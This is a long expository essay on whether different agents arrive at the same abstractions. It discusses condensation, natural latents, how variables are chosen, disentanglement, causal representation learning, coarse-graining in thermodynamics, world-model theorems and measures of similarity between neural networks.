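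score(B) = the sum of H(Y(A) | the notes above A), over every group A that overlaps B.

The notes above A are those with all of A's tags and at least one more. A clerk who fetches Y(A) always fetches them too, so Y(A) doesn't need to repeat their contents. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers to B. If it equals that entropy for every B, the condensation is *perfect*.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits any excess over this minimum into two parts. One is the dependence between notes that the notes above them don't account for. The separate files have this defect because the first two both contain s, so someone who asks both questions reads one extra bit. The other is the uncertainty that remains about the fetched notes once the answers are known. The single file has this defect because the answer (s,a) doesn't determine b or c, which are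 the two extra bits the reader had to read.

A perfect condensation has neither defect. Each note can be worked out from any one of the answers it contributes to, and the notes for two different questions are independent of each other given the notes that the questions share.

Eisenstat's comparison theorem applies when two people, Alice and Bob, each have a perfect condensation of the same answers. For every group A, Alice's Y(A) and the notes above it together determine Bob's Y(A) and the notes above it, and vice versa.

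The argument resembles the one for natural latents. Suppose Alice has a note with tags for all three questions. She can work out its contents from the first answer alone, and Bob can work out the first answer from his notes for the first question. His notes for the first question therefore determine Alice's note, and so do his notes for the second. These two sets of notes are independent given the notes they share, so the shared notes mediate between them. A mediator determines anything redundant, so Bob's shared notes alone determine Alice's note. Repeating this step with the third question shows that the notes Bob uses for all three questions determine Alice's note.

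In the example, Alice and Bob must therefore both have s, or s with its labels swapped, as their note for all three questions, but they need not both have a. Alice could keep a as her private note for the first question, while Bob keeps a bit that records whether a matches s. Both filing systems are perfect, since anyone who answers the question also reads s. Yet Alice's private bit gives no information about Bob's. The theorem guarantees only that s and the private note together give the same information in both systems. So it determines the most widely shared concept on its own, but narrower concepts only in combination with the ones above them.

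Few real systems allow perfect condensation. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points on a plane, grouped into four clusters that are arranged in two pairs. A model that generates all the points from one undivided code scores well only on questions about all 36. A model with separate variables for the centre of each pair, the centre of each cluster and the clusters' common shape comes close to the best possible score for questions about most subsets of the points. It isn't perfect, because one point gives only an estimate of its cluster's centre.

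Eisenstat proved an approximate version of the theorem for such cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he describes when this version gives useful results. There must not be too many notes, a large enough sample of the relevant answers must nearly determine each note, and the notes must be nearly independent given the ones they share. If the notes' groups of questions also differ enough, he expects Alice's notes to match Bob's one to one. Otherwise, a small set of Bob's notes determines each of hers.

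A random walk shows why one-to-one matching can be too strict a requirement. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to answer questions about where a walker is after each step, and every step is equally likely to go forward or back. Alice records the walker's position at a few times and estimates the positions in between. Bob does the same but picks different times. None of Alice's records matches any of Bob's, but she can use a few of his to estimate roughly where the walker was at one of her times.

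The theory is harder to apply to pictures. In a picture of a tree and one of its branches, for example, the questions could be the colours at various points. Someone who sees only some of the points should be able to work out roughly where the tree is without knowing the shape of the branch. This is possible if the tree is much larger than the branch, but less clearly possible if they are closer in size. Eisenstat thinks the distributions of colours in many visual scenes will not meet his conditions. This is a serious gap, because "tree" and "branch" are the kind of concepts the theory should explain.

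### Changing the list of questions

The concept s remains if we remove any one of the three questions, because the other two still depend on it. If we remove two, leaving one answer such as (s,a), the best filing system is a single two-bit note that doesn't separate s from a. If answering the questions requires only a, b and c, s disappears.

Two concepts can also merge. If the answers are (s,a,b) and (s,a,c), the shared note is the pair (s,a), and the list gives no reason to treat s as a separate concept. Adding a question whose answer includes s but not a would separate them again.

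Kirchner's experiments show the same dependence in real text. His questions asked which word stood at each position in a short passage, and he used features from language models as candidate concepts. In the openings of children's stories, a feature for "once upon a time there was a" carried information about all eight positions, and using shared features saved bits. In random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. Kirchner points out that these passages lack concepts tied to fixed positions, which he chose to ask about, and that web text could still have other shared concepts. He suggests that asking about noun phrases or clauses might work better. He has not yet tested whether two good condensations contain the same concepts.

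Combining questions can also affect which concepts are useful. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) considers a coin that almost always lands heads, in a version of the theory that measures the length of written strings instead of entropy. Recording one flip takes at least one digit however biased the coin is, so a note about the bias saves no space when each question covers one flip. If a single question covers many flips, their record can be compressed and the bias becomes a useful concept.

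Adding a question can make perfect condensation impossible. Suppose a fourth question is whether the number of 1s among s, a and b is even. The answers to the first two questions together determine this, but neither gives any information about it alone. Demski traces the general problem to cases like this, in which variables jointly provide information that they don't provide separately (their interaction information is negative).

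The clerks could give the fourth answer its own one-bit note. Or they could add a tag for the fourth question to the notes for s, a and b and let the visitor work it out. The two systems require different amounts of reading in only four cases:

| Questions asked together | Least possible | Own note | Worked out from s, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
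| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Which system is better depends on how often visitors ask each combination. Demski notes that these frequencies don't matter when there is a perfect condensation, because one system is then best for every combination. Soto's problem of choosing weights therefore remains unless the list allows a perfect or nearly perfect condensation. Still, s has its own note in both systems, while the answer to the fourth question has one only in the first, so s is the more robust concept in that sense.

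If the list contains every yes-or-no question about the four bits, nothing can be shared. In a perfect condensation, a note shared by two questions must be recoverable from the answer to either one alone. For yes-or-no questions about these bits, this is possible only if the two questions are identical or exact opposites. Condensation therefore also needs a list that leaves most questions out, and the theory doesn't specify who should draw it up. Demski reads the list as containing the questions that interest us.

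The comparison theorem doesn't apply to agents with different interests, because their lists of questions differ, but they may still arrive at the same concept. If Alice's answers are (s,a) and (s,b), and Bob's are (s,c) and (s,d), where d is another independent bit, they have no question in common, but both will store s separately from the other bits.

How often this happens depends on how many questions the agents have. Suppose each agent draws its questions at random from a large pool in which one in ten needs s, and the questions have nothing else in common. An agent will file s separately if at least two of its questions need it. The chance of this is 1% for an agent with two questions, 61% for one with twenty and 97% for one with fifty. So agents with broad interests would usually share s, even though most of their questions don't need it. This fits Wentworth's expectation that general-purpose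 agents converge more than narrow ones. But convergence also depends on the pool. If only one question in a thousand needs s, an agent with fifty questions has about a 0.1% chance of filing it separately.

### What condensation and natural latents take as given

Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, one uses the latent as the note for all the observables and puts each observable itself in a private note. The conditioned score counts only the details that the latent leaves out. Conversely, the notes in a good condensation that contribute to more than one observable together form a latent that approximately satisfies mediation and a weaker form of redundancy, in which working out the latent may require all but one of the observables.

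Condensation also covers cases that have no single natural latent. If the three answers are (s,a), (s,b) and c, only a constant is redundant, because nothing else can be worked out from each answer separately. But a constant doesn't explain why the first two answers are related, so the three together have no natural latent, although the first two do. Condensation assigns s to the first two questions without anyone having to decide beforehand which answers belong together.

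Both theories need a set of variables to start from. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture theirs as parts of the world that are separate in space or time, though their mathematics doesn't require this. Eisenstat avoids the word "observables" because, as Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. His variables can be questions of interest or concepts the agents already have. The agents must agree that these variables exist but need not be able to observe them directly. The comparison theorem also assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the answers.

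Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective. According to Demski, Eisenstat wants to describe what different agents can have in common without assuming that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, because once the variables are fixed and the conditions hold, there is a correct set of concepts up to translation. The choice of variables still depends on an agent's interests, and neither theorem covers that choice.

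## Whether the choice of variables brings the question back

Like condensation and Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, resampling and the Telephone Theorem need someone to divide the world into variables first. If that division reflects what the person wanted to know, the resulting abstraction depends on a question, even though no question appears in the definition.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles on a line, either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists also describe such a system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance vector between them, and these two quantities may share no information.

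For example, suppose the positions x₁ and x₂ of the two particles are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation 0.8. The mutual information of two such variables with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which here is 0.74 bits. Now describe the particles by the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which is twice the centre of mass if the masses are equal, and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. The covariance of s and d is the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the mutual information of s and d is 0 bits. The new description still contains all the information about the positions, because x₁ and x₂ can be calculated from s and d.

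A constant is therefore an exact natural latent between s and d, but it has a mediation error of 0.74 bits between x₁ and x₂. Someone who thinks in positions needs a concept to explain why they match, but someone who thinks in sums and differences does not.

There are also descriptions in between. If we plot x₁ against x₂ and rotate the axes, the new coordinates share an amount of information that depends on the angle:

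| Rotation of the axes | Bits shared |
|---|---|
| 0° (the two positions) | 0.74 |
| 15° | 0.61 |
| 30° | 0.27 |
| 45° (sum and difference, rescaled) | 0 |

The translation theorem can't settle which angle is right, since it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the observables.

### The reply from locality

Wentworth answered that physics favours one division, into separate patches of space and time. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches that are far apart, and that an evolving agent's senses would not mix them by default. The description of each patch can still vary, but this is harmless because recoding one variable on its own doesn't change how much information it shares with others.

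He suggested resampling very tightly coupled variables together in small groups. If the two particles are neighbours, this means erasing and redrawing both at once. Their shared side would then no longer count as redundant in either description unless other parts of the system also carried information about it. This removes the conflict in the two-particle example.

Jenner was not convinced that it works for larger systems. Physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and each of these variables depends on all the particles. Jenner found this description very reasonable, so he thought Wentworth must have meant something narrower by "reasonable". He also pointed out that many small changes of variables can add up to a global one. For example, one can replace the first two positions in a list of 1,000 with their centre of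 mass and their separation, then combine that centre of mass with the third position in the same way, and continue down the list. Each step changes only two numbers, but after 999 steps one of the numbers is the centre of mass of all 1,000 particles.

Local forces can even favour variables that aren't local. Suppose two particles are each attached by a spring to their own resting place, and a third spring, four times as stiff, connects them to each other. In thermal equilibrium, their positions have a correlation of 0.8. The sum and difference of the positions each oscillate at their own frequency without affecting the other, so they make the motion easier to predict. In a solid, the corresponding variables are vibrations that extend through the whole solid, and physicists use them to calculate how much heat it can store.

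Locality is still a good reason to expect similar starting points in creatures that sense and act on nearby things. But it is an extra premise that none of the theorems about natural abstractions provides. It also doesn't determine how large the patches should be, and whether a natural latent exists can depend on how the variables are grouped, as with the rolls of the die. It is also unclear how to apply locality to a language model, which receives words rather than patches of space.

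### Recovering variables from data

A learner might find the right variables in the data, so that nobody needs to choose them. Machine learning researchers have studied this possibility under the name *disentanglement*. They assume that a few independent factors, such as the shape, colour and position of an object, generate each picture. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its numbers.

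Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, with new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. For example, if two factors are independent standard normal variables, rotating the axes by 45° gives another such pair. A model built on the new factors can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method given only the pictures can't tell which model produced them, so it must give the wrong factors for at least one of the models. As with the ugly duckling theorem, choosing one description requires something beyond the data.

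Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not reliably identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, since real data may have structure that a bias suited to the data can exploit, but they want researchers to state that bias openly.

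In one well-known exception, the data do determine the factors, apart from their order and scale, because the factors are independent, don't have normal distributions and mix only linearly. For example, two uniformly distributed factors fill a square, and a linear mixture turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides still show the original axes. A cloud of normally distributed points has no such sides. The exception doesn't hold in general once the mixing can be nonlinear.

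*Causal representation learning* adds other kinds of information. It aims to recover hidden causes from data such as images, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists several sources of this information, including interventions on the causes, pairs of observations before and after an intervention, sequences in time, and several views of the same scene. It also describes a result by Buchholz and colleagues in which the function that produces the data from the causes can be almost any nonlinear function, and the learner need not know which cause each intervention changed. The result assumes that the causes influence one another linearly, with normally distributed noise.

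According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), if each intervention changes a single cause, the number of different environments required grows at least in proportion to the number of causes. If an intervention can change several causes at once, fewer environments are enough in principle, and the paper derives error bounds for that case with limited data.

### What an intervention picks out

Interventions seem to give a reason to prefer one set of variables, which the two-particle example lacked. If an experimenter pushes the left particle one unit to the right and holds the other still, only x₁ changes, while s and d both increase by one. This favours positions as the separate variables. But if she can only tilt the tray that both particles are on, they move together. When each moves one unit, s changes by two and d stays the same, which favours the sum and the difference. Which variables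 she can change separately therefore depends on her equipment.

Philosophers have had the same dispute about causes. *Green and grue causal variables* builds on Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. It extends the result to a standard class of linear causal models and examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help someone choose a set. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, agrees that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but assumes that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for choosing between them.

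An intervention may itself be ambiguous. "Raise this patient's total cholesterol" could mean raising either of two kinds of cholesterol, which have different effects on the heart. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. If Dong is right, we have to say which effect we care about before we can use interventions to choose variables, and that is a question in the sense used here.

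The methods also work less well in practice than in theory. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a real optical experiment with a lamp whose red, green and blue light can be adjusted, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and some sensors. The hidden causes are the three brightness settings and the two filter angles. A simple model trained on their true values could recover all five from the images, so the images do contain the necessary information.

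None of the three methods recovered the causes consistently. One method, which used 60,000 images from six environments, produced estimates with an average correlation of 0.89 with the true causes on images from a noise-free simulator. On real images, the correlation fell to 0.29, and the method produced very different causal graphs on each of five runs. Another method, which compares several views, could not separate the two filter angles, even though one view contained an almost perfect measurement of one angle. Gamella and colleagues note that their test covers only the assumptions about how causes produce observations, because they themselves chose the relations among the causes.

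The two-particle problem also arises with the filters, which are part of a real device. The image's brightness depends on the difference between the filters' angles, and the separate angles affect only reflections near the image's edge. Someone who wanted to predict the brightness would therefore track the difference. The test treats the two separate angles as the correct variables because those are what the experimenters can turn. That standard is sensible for finding a machine's controls, but outside a laboratory there is usually no known set of controls to check against.

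### Factored space models

A less demanding aim is to use mathematics that doesn't favour the variables someone happened to write down. Causal graphs do favour them, because each listed variable becomes a node, and a graph can't always represent how variables are related when some are functions of others. For example, let Y be the average energy of some molecules and Z a noisy thermometer reading of Y. Someone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from the separate energies, and someone who knows all the energies learns nothing more about Z from Y. No causal graph can represent both facts while also showing that Z depends on the molecules.

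Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, replace the graph with a set of independent *factors*. The possible states of the world form a grid with one axis for each factor. Every function of the factors counts as a variable, so the temperature of a gas is as much a variable as the energy of one molecule. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. The paper also defines structural independence given a third variable.

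Their main theorem is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. For example, suppose the factors are two coin tosses. If both coins are fair, the first toss gives no information about whether the two match, as in the earlier three-bit example. But if the second coin has a 51% chance of heads, the first toss does give some information, so the independence depended on the exact probabilities. The two tosses are structurally independent because they stay independent however biased the coins are.

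This distinction is useful for the two particles. (The theorem covers only finite sets of states, so this is an illustration.) In one model, the factors are s and d. In another, the factors are a shared displacement z, with variance 0.8, and separate disturbances e₁ and e₂, each with variance 0.2, so that

x₁ = z + e₁ and x₂ = z + e₂.

Both models give the same distribution of positions. In the model with factors s and d, the sum and difference are structurally independent. In the other model, the histories of the sum and difference both include e₁ and e₂, and the two are independent only because the disturbances have equal variance. Doubling the variance of e₁ would give the sum and difference a correlation of about 0.13. Data from several environments could therefore show which model is wrong, but data from one could not.

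Garrabrant and colleagues assume the factors are given and don't offer a way to choose them. They note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. One could prefer models in which every independence in the data is structural, but this property is defined relative to a chosen family of variables. Both models have the property if the family contains only the two positions, but the model with separate disturbances lacks it if the family also contains s and d. So the framework can be used to compare divisions, but someone still has to choose which variables to include in the comparison.

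### Coarse-graining in thermodynamics

Temperature and entropy are the standard examples of natural abstractions, and critics have argued that even these depend on a choice by the observer. Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas using the number of microscopic states that fit its large-scale description. In classical physics, positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many such states. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible states into small cells, a step called *coarse-graining*. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of these cells. Entropy calculated from the exact probabilities of all the microscopic states also never changes over time. It can rise only after someone averages the probabilities within each cell.

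*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) reviews attempts to justify the cells. One is that our instruments can't measure finer details, but opponents answer that a fact about our knowledge has no place in an explanation of how gases behave. Another is that nature has separate microscopic and macroscopic scales. No such separation is evident in classical mechanics, though quantum mechanics limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. Neither attempt explains why physicists should divide up position and momentum rather than energy.

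The best reply is that the choice of cell size makes no difference to anything measurable. Suppose a gas expands from one litre to two at constant temperature. The position of one molecule then contributes the following entropy:

| Size of cell | Bits before | Bits after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cubic millimetre | 19.9 | 20.9 | 1 |
| 1 cubic micrometre | 49.8 | 50.8 | 1 |

Experiments measure the increase, which doesn't depend on the cells, although the totals do. *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) makes this point about thermodynamic quantities in general, and calls it troubling that such arbitrary choices lead to such objective results.

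The rise in entropy is real, not an illusion created by the cells. According to *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021), coarse-graining allows entropy to increase but doesn't force it to, so finding that it does increase for a given set of cells is a discovery about the system. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* quotes Karl Popper, who thought it absurd to believe that pennies fall randomly because we don't know their starting conditions.

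*Coarse grains* goes further and uses a system's own dynamics to pick the cells, though it accepts that no law of nature defines them. In its examples, the dynamics mostly groups states by position, because particles often interact only with others nearby. This supports Wentworth's claim that physics favours local variables, but the paper adds that space is not the only criterion.

These replies are convincing about the size of the cells, but less so about which properties to distinguish. If a container has one isotope of neon on the left and another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure, the isotopes mix when the partition between them is removed. The entropy rises by one bit per atom for an observer who can tell them apart, but doesn't change for one who can't. Each value is right for what that observer can do, since only the first could have used the separation to extract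 work. The physics determines the entropy once the properties are fixed, but it doesn't require every observer to track the isotopes.

### A division that no question chose

A division into parts would be independent of any question if a rule could derive exactly one such division from the physical system alone. Some physicists have looked for such a rule in quantum mechanics, where the state of the whole world is a vector in a *Hilbert space*, and an operator, the *Hamiltonian*, determines the possible energies and how the state changes. Neither the space nor the Hamiltonian comes already divided into parts. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) argues that the list of possible energies almost always determines a unique division into locally interacting parts, if one exists. The physics would then determine the division without any observer's choice.

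*Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) disputes this and argues that any such method gives infinitely many divisions. If we change a successful division in a way that leaves the Hamiltonian as it was, the new parts have the same energies and interact in the same way, so the energies give no reason to choose one division over the other. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count these as different divisions. The paper also argues that even if the result were unique, its parts could not become entangled, whereas the parts of real quantum systems can.

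*Quantum Mereology* (2020) uses the state as well as the Hamiltonian to look for a division into parts that behave almost classically. The state adds information for choosing a division, but the physicist supplies the preference for classical behaviour, and the paper describes its goal as finding the "most useful" division. Still, this preference is much broader than an interest in the pressure of a particular gas.

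Even if no single division into variables is correct, an abstraction could also be independent of the division if it came out the same under very different ones. A metal bar shows how demanding this test is. We can divide the bar into regions, or describe it by the vibrations that run through its whole length. In a simple classical model, a million velocities from any region give the temperature to within about 0.14%, and so do the velocities of any million vibrations. Temperature is therefore redundant in both descriptions, but the bar's location is redundant only in the first. Every region reveals roughly where the bar is, whereas in the second description the bar's centre of mass is a single separate variable, and the vibrations give no information about it. The location counts as a natural abstraction only for someone who has already divided the bar into regions. Concepts such as "chair"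 and "dog" also depend on where matter is and how it is arranged, so the case for calling them natural relies heavily on Wentworth's premise about locality.

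## Whether agents with different goals share abstractions

Harwood's two agents on the pixel board had the same senses and divided the world into the same variables, but they needed different concepts because they had different goals. However, each agent had only one fixed goal. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth answered that goals matter less as agents become more general. A weak or narrow agent may use only a few natural abstractions, and its goal influences which ones, but a fully general and capable agent has to be able to use nearly all of them, so its particular goal should make little difference.

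### Goals that arrive late

In the games that Wentworth described to Soto, players have to decide what to remember before they know how to win. For example, a traveller reads a timetable of trains to eight towns and leaves the station, and an hour later someone tells her where to go. If she had known the town in advance, she could have remembered one departure time, but since she didn't, she has to remember all eight. A second traveller who will end up going to a different town has to remember the same eight times.

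Suppose an agent makes an observation, stores a memory of it and only then learns its goal. To always act as well as possible, it can store two observations as the same memory only if no goal it might receive calls for different actions after them. Each possible goal can therefore add distinctions that the memory must preserve. Agents that might receive the same goals need to preserve the same distinctions, even if they end up with different goals.

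This explains why the two travellers remember the same things, but not why those things would fit into a small summary. If any goal might come up, the agent has to remember everything it saw that could matter later. Wentworth therefore also needs his claim that most details have no predictable effect later, and so aren't worth remembering for any goal.

The argument also assumes that agents have enough memory. A traveller who can remember only three of the times will choose those for the towns she thinks she is most likely to visit, and someone with other expectations will choose other towns. The agents' purposes then affect what they remember again, through the probabilities they give to different goals.

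Wentworth doesn't expect a general agent to track every abstraction all the time, because the world is too big. He claims that people could learn basically any natural abstraction once they needed it, and that the AI systems he worries about could too. Even if such a system cared about patterns of molecules, he thinks a person who paid attention could understand its concept. Soto added that agents that keep extending their senses with instruments, as people did with infrared light, should become able to track similar things. He found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument.

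An agent may be able to learn a concept that it doesn't currently use. A beekeeper and a bridge engineer could each learn the other's trade, but until they do, they will notice different things about the same valley. This part of the argument therefore supports the claim that capable minds can learn each other's concepts, but it is less informative about which concepts two agents with different goals will have at a given moment.

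### Many goals require a predictive model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System". The theorem proves less than its title claims. Wentworth, who seems to need the stronger claim, complained in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that it "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. That rule could be to take the same action in every state, which would not model the environment.

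Richens and colleagues proved a result that does concern prediction. It applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the complete state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, called a *transition probability*.

The agent receives goals with one or more steps. For example, a maintenance robot may have to carry out a series of repairs in the right order, or else find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's *depth* is its number of steps. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's permitted failure rate.

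Someone who knows how such an agent would act for each goal can then estimate every transition probability P. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses its choice as evidence of which is more likely to succeed. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We could ask the agent to pull it 100 times, aiming for the door to open either more than k times or at most k times. The best choice changes from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, so the k at which the agent switches reveals the probability. The proof needs only about n goals of this kind, although the theorem's statement mentions all of them.

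With a failure rate of 10%, the formula allows the following errors:

| Depth of goals | Largest error when P = 0.5 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0047 |

At depth 51, the error in the estimate of the rare transition's probability can be twice the probability itself. An agent with limited goals can therefore know almost nothing about rare events, and Richens and colleagues conclude that it needs only a sparse model of the common ones.

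An experiment also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The longer the agents trained, the deeper the goals they could achieve. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. Even so, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

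An agent needs such a model to plan over several steps, but not if it cares only about the result of its next action. An agent of the second kind would press the left button if that works 90% of the time and the right one 80%, but it would do the same if the figures were 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its choices place no limits on any transition probability.

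*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose their actions partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information for someone to compute a model of the environment.

### Why the same predictions can go with different concepts

If two agents are both good at enough goals, their policies encode nearly the same transition probabilities, however different their training was. But they don't necessarily share the same concepts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and in this theorem it means only a table of transition probabilities. For 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. One agent might group the states into "safe" and "dangerous"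 while another groups them differently, and the table would be the same.

Richens and colleagues take the list of states as given, so their theorem can't show how an agent would divide up the world. An agent could use a complete table, like the full description of a system in the first section, to answer any question about what happens next, so the table gives no reason to prefer any particular summary.

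Two agents that are equally good at every goal could even disagree about causes. Suppose the state has two parts, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. Almost any transition probabilities are also compatible with Y influencing X. An agent can plan perfectly with either belief as long as the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent would need to know which part influences the other to adapt when the environment changes, so adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals.

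The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues recover the true transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but they say this doesn't show that the agent plans with them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly says that the older theorem and Wentworth's simple repair of it may describe how an agent behaves but imply nothing about its internal structure.

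Still, the result supports the assumption in Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem that both agents make the same predictions. If agents with different purposes are each competent at many goals, there is reason to expect them to make roughly the same predictions, though they would also have to agree on the observables.

### One goal permits a crude model

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn to act by receiving rewards. An agent in a large environment can save effort by treating several states as one, which is called *state abstraction*. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires a good abstraction to preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time needed for learning or planning. The reward determines which behaviour is optimal, so which abstractions are good depends on the agent's goal.

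Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged state abstractions in a hierarchy from fine to coarse. In their work, the *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less.

| An abstraction may merge two states if they have | What it can lose |
|---|---|
| for every action, the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group of states | details that never affect rewards |
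| the same value for every action | whether a value of 5 comes from a sure 5 points or an even chance of 10 |
| the same best action | how much better that action is than the others |

States that meet one condition also meet the conditions below it, so the groups never get smaller further down the table. A robot that must leave a building might need only four groups of rooms at the coarsest level, one for each direction it can move. If someone moves the exit, the groups change.

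Even the finest level depends on the reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all states meet the first condition, and the agent can merge them into one group, however much regular structure the world contains.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how a model can become more complete as an agent's purposes multiply. A model here consists of expected rewards r and transition probabilities. To plan with it, an agent takes a function v that gives each state a number and calculates what a policy π would earn by looking one step ahead:

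(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

A is the action that π chooses in state s, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every combination. An agent that will use only those policies and functions has no reason to prefer either model.

Suppose tomorrow's weather will be sun, rain or snow. An ice-cream seller gives sun a value of 1 and everything else 0. Her model must have the right probability of sun, but it can divide the remaining probability between rain and snow in any way. If she also gives ski lessons when it snows, her model must have the right probability of snow too. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of rain must then also be right, and her model must match the true one.

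Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of permitted models, and with enough of them only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. They also give an upper bound on how many of the model's numbers remain free. For example, a transition model with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free numbers. With enough policies to cover every action, 5 independent functions leave at most 1,500 of them free, 10 leave at most 1,000, and 20 leave none.

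A function adds nothing if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. Agents with different purposes can therefore need the same model. A man who sells umbrellas and clears snow cares about rain and snow, so he needs all three probabilities, as the ice-cream seller does. She could organise this information around sun and snow, while he could organise it around rain and snow. As with the two particles in the previous section, the shared information doesn't determine which quantities to treat as basic.

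A model of limited size may also have to sacrifice general accuracy to serve a particular purpose. Among models small enough to store, the one that best predicts the next state can give the wrong values, even when another of them gives exactly the right ones. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the principle allows agents to learn models that leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

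These results are compatible with the world-model theorem. An agent with one goal can use a crude model adapted to that goal, but it needs more of the full model as it takes on more goals. Wentworth is right that the more general an agent is, the less any particular purpose affects what it must know. But a full model is not a small summary, and an agent that can't store one has to choose which goals to serve well.

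### Measuring similarity between networks

Researchers can test whether different systems learn the same things by comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. The paper surveys many examples of networks becoming more alike and reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds measure distances between data points in increasingly similar ways.

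A network turns each input into a long list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the order and meaning of the numbers differ between networks. Instead, they give both networks matching inputs, such as pictures for a vision model and their captions for a language model, and compare which inputs each network represents as similar.

One measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share. If k is 10 and the networks share four of a picture's ten neighbours, the score for that picture is 0.4. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a global measure that compares the arrangement of all the inputs.

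In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's size can inflate these scores. If two people each described ten paintings with thousands of random numbers, the paintings would all be about equally far apart in both descriptions. The descriptions would seem to agree even though neither contained any information about the paintings. For CKA, this chance similarity grows roughly with the number of values per input divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models Gröger and colleagues tested.

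Mutual nearest neighbours has much less of this problem. Its expected score for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%, however many values each network uses.

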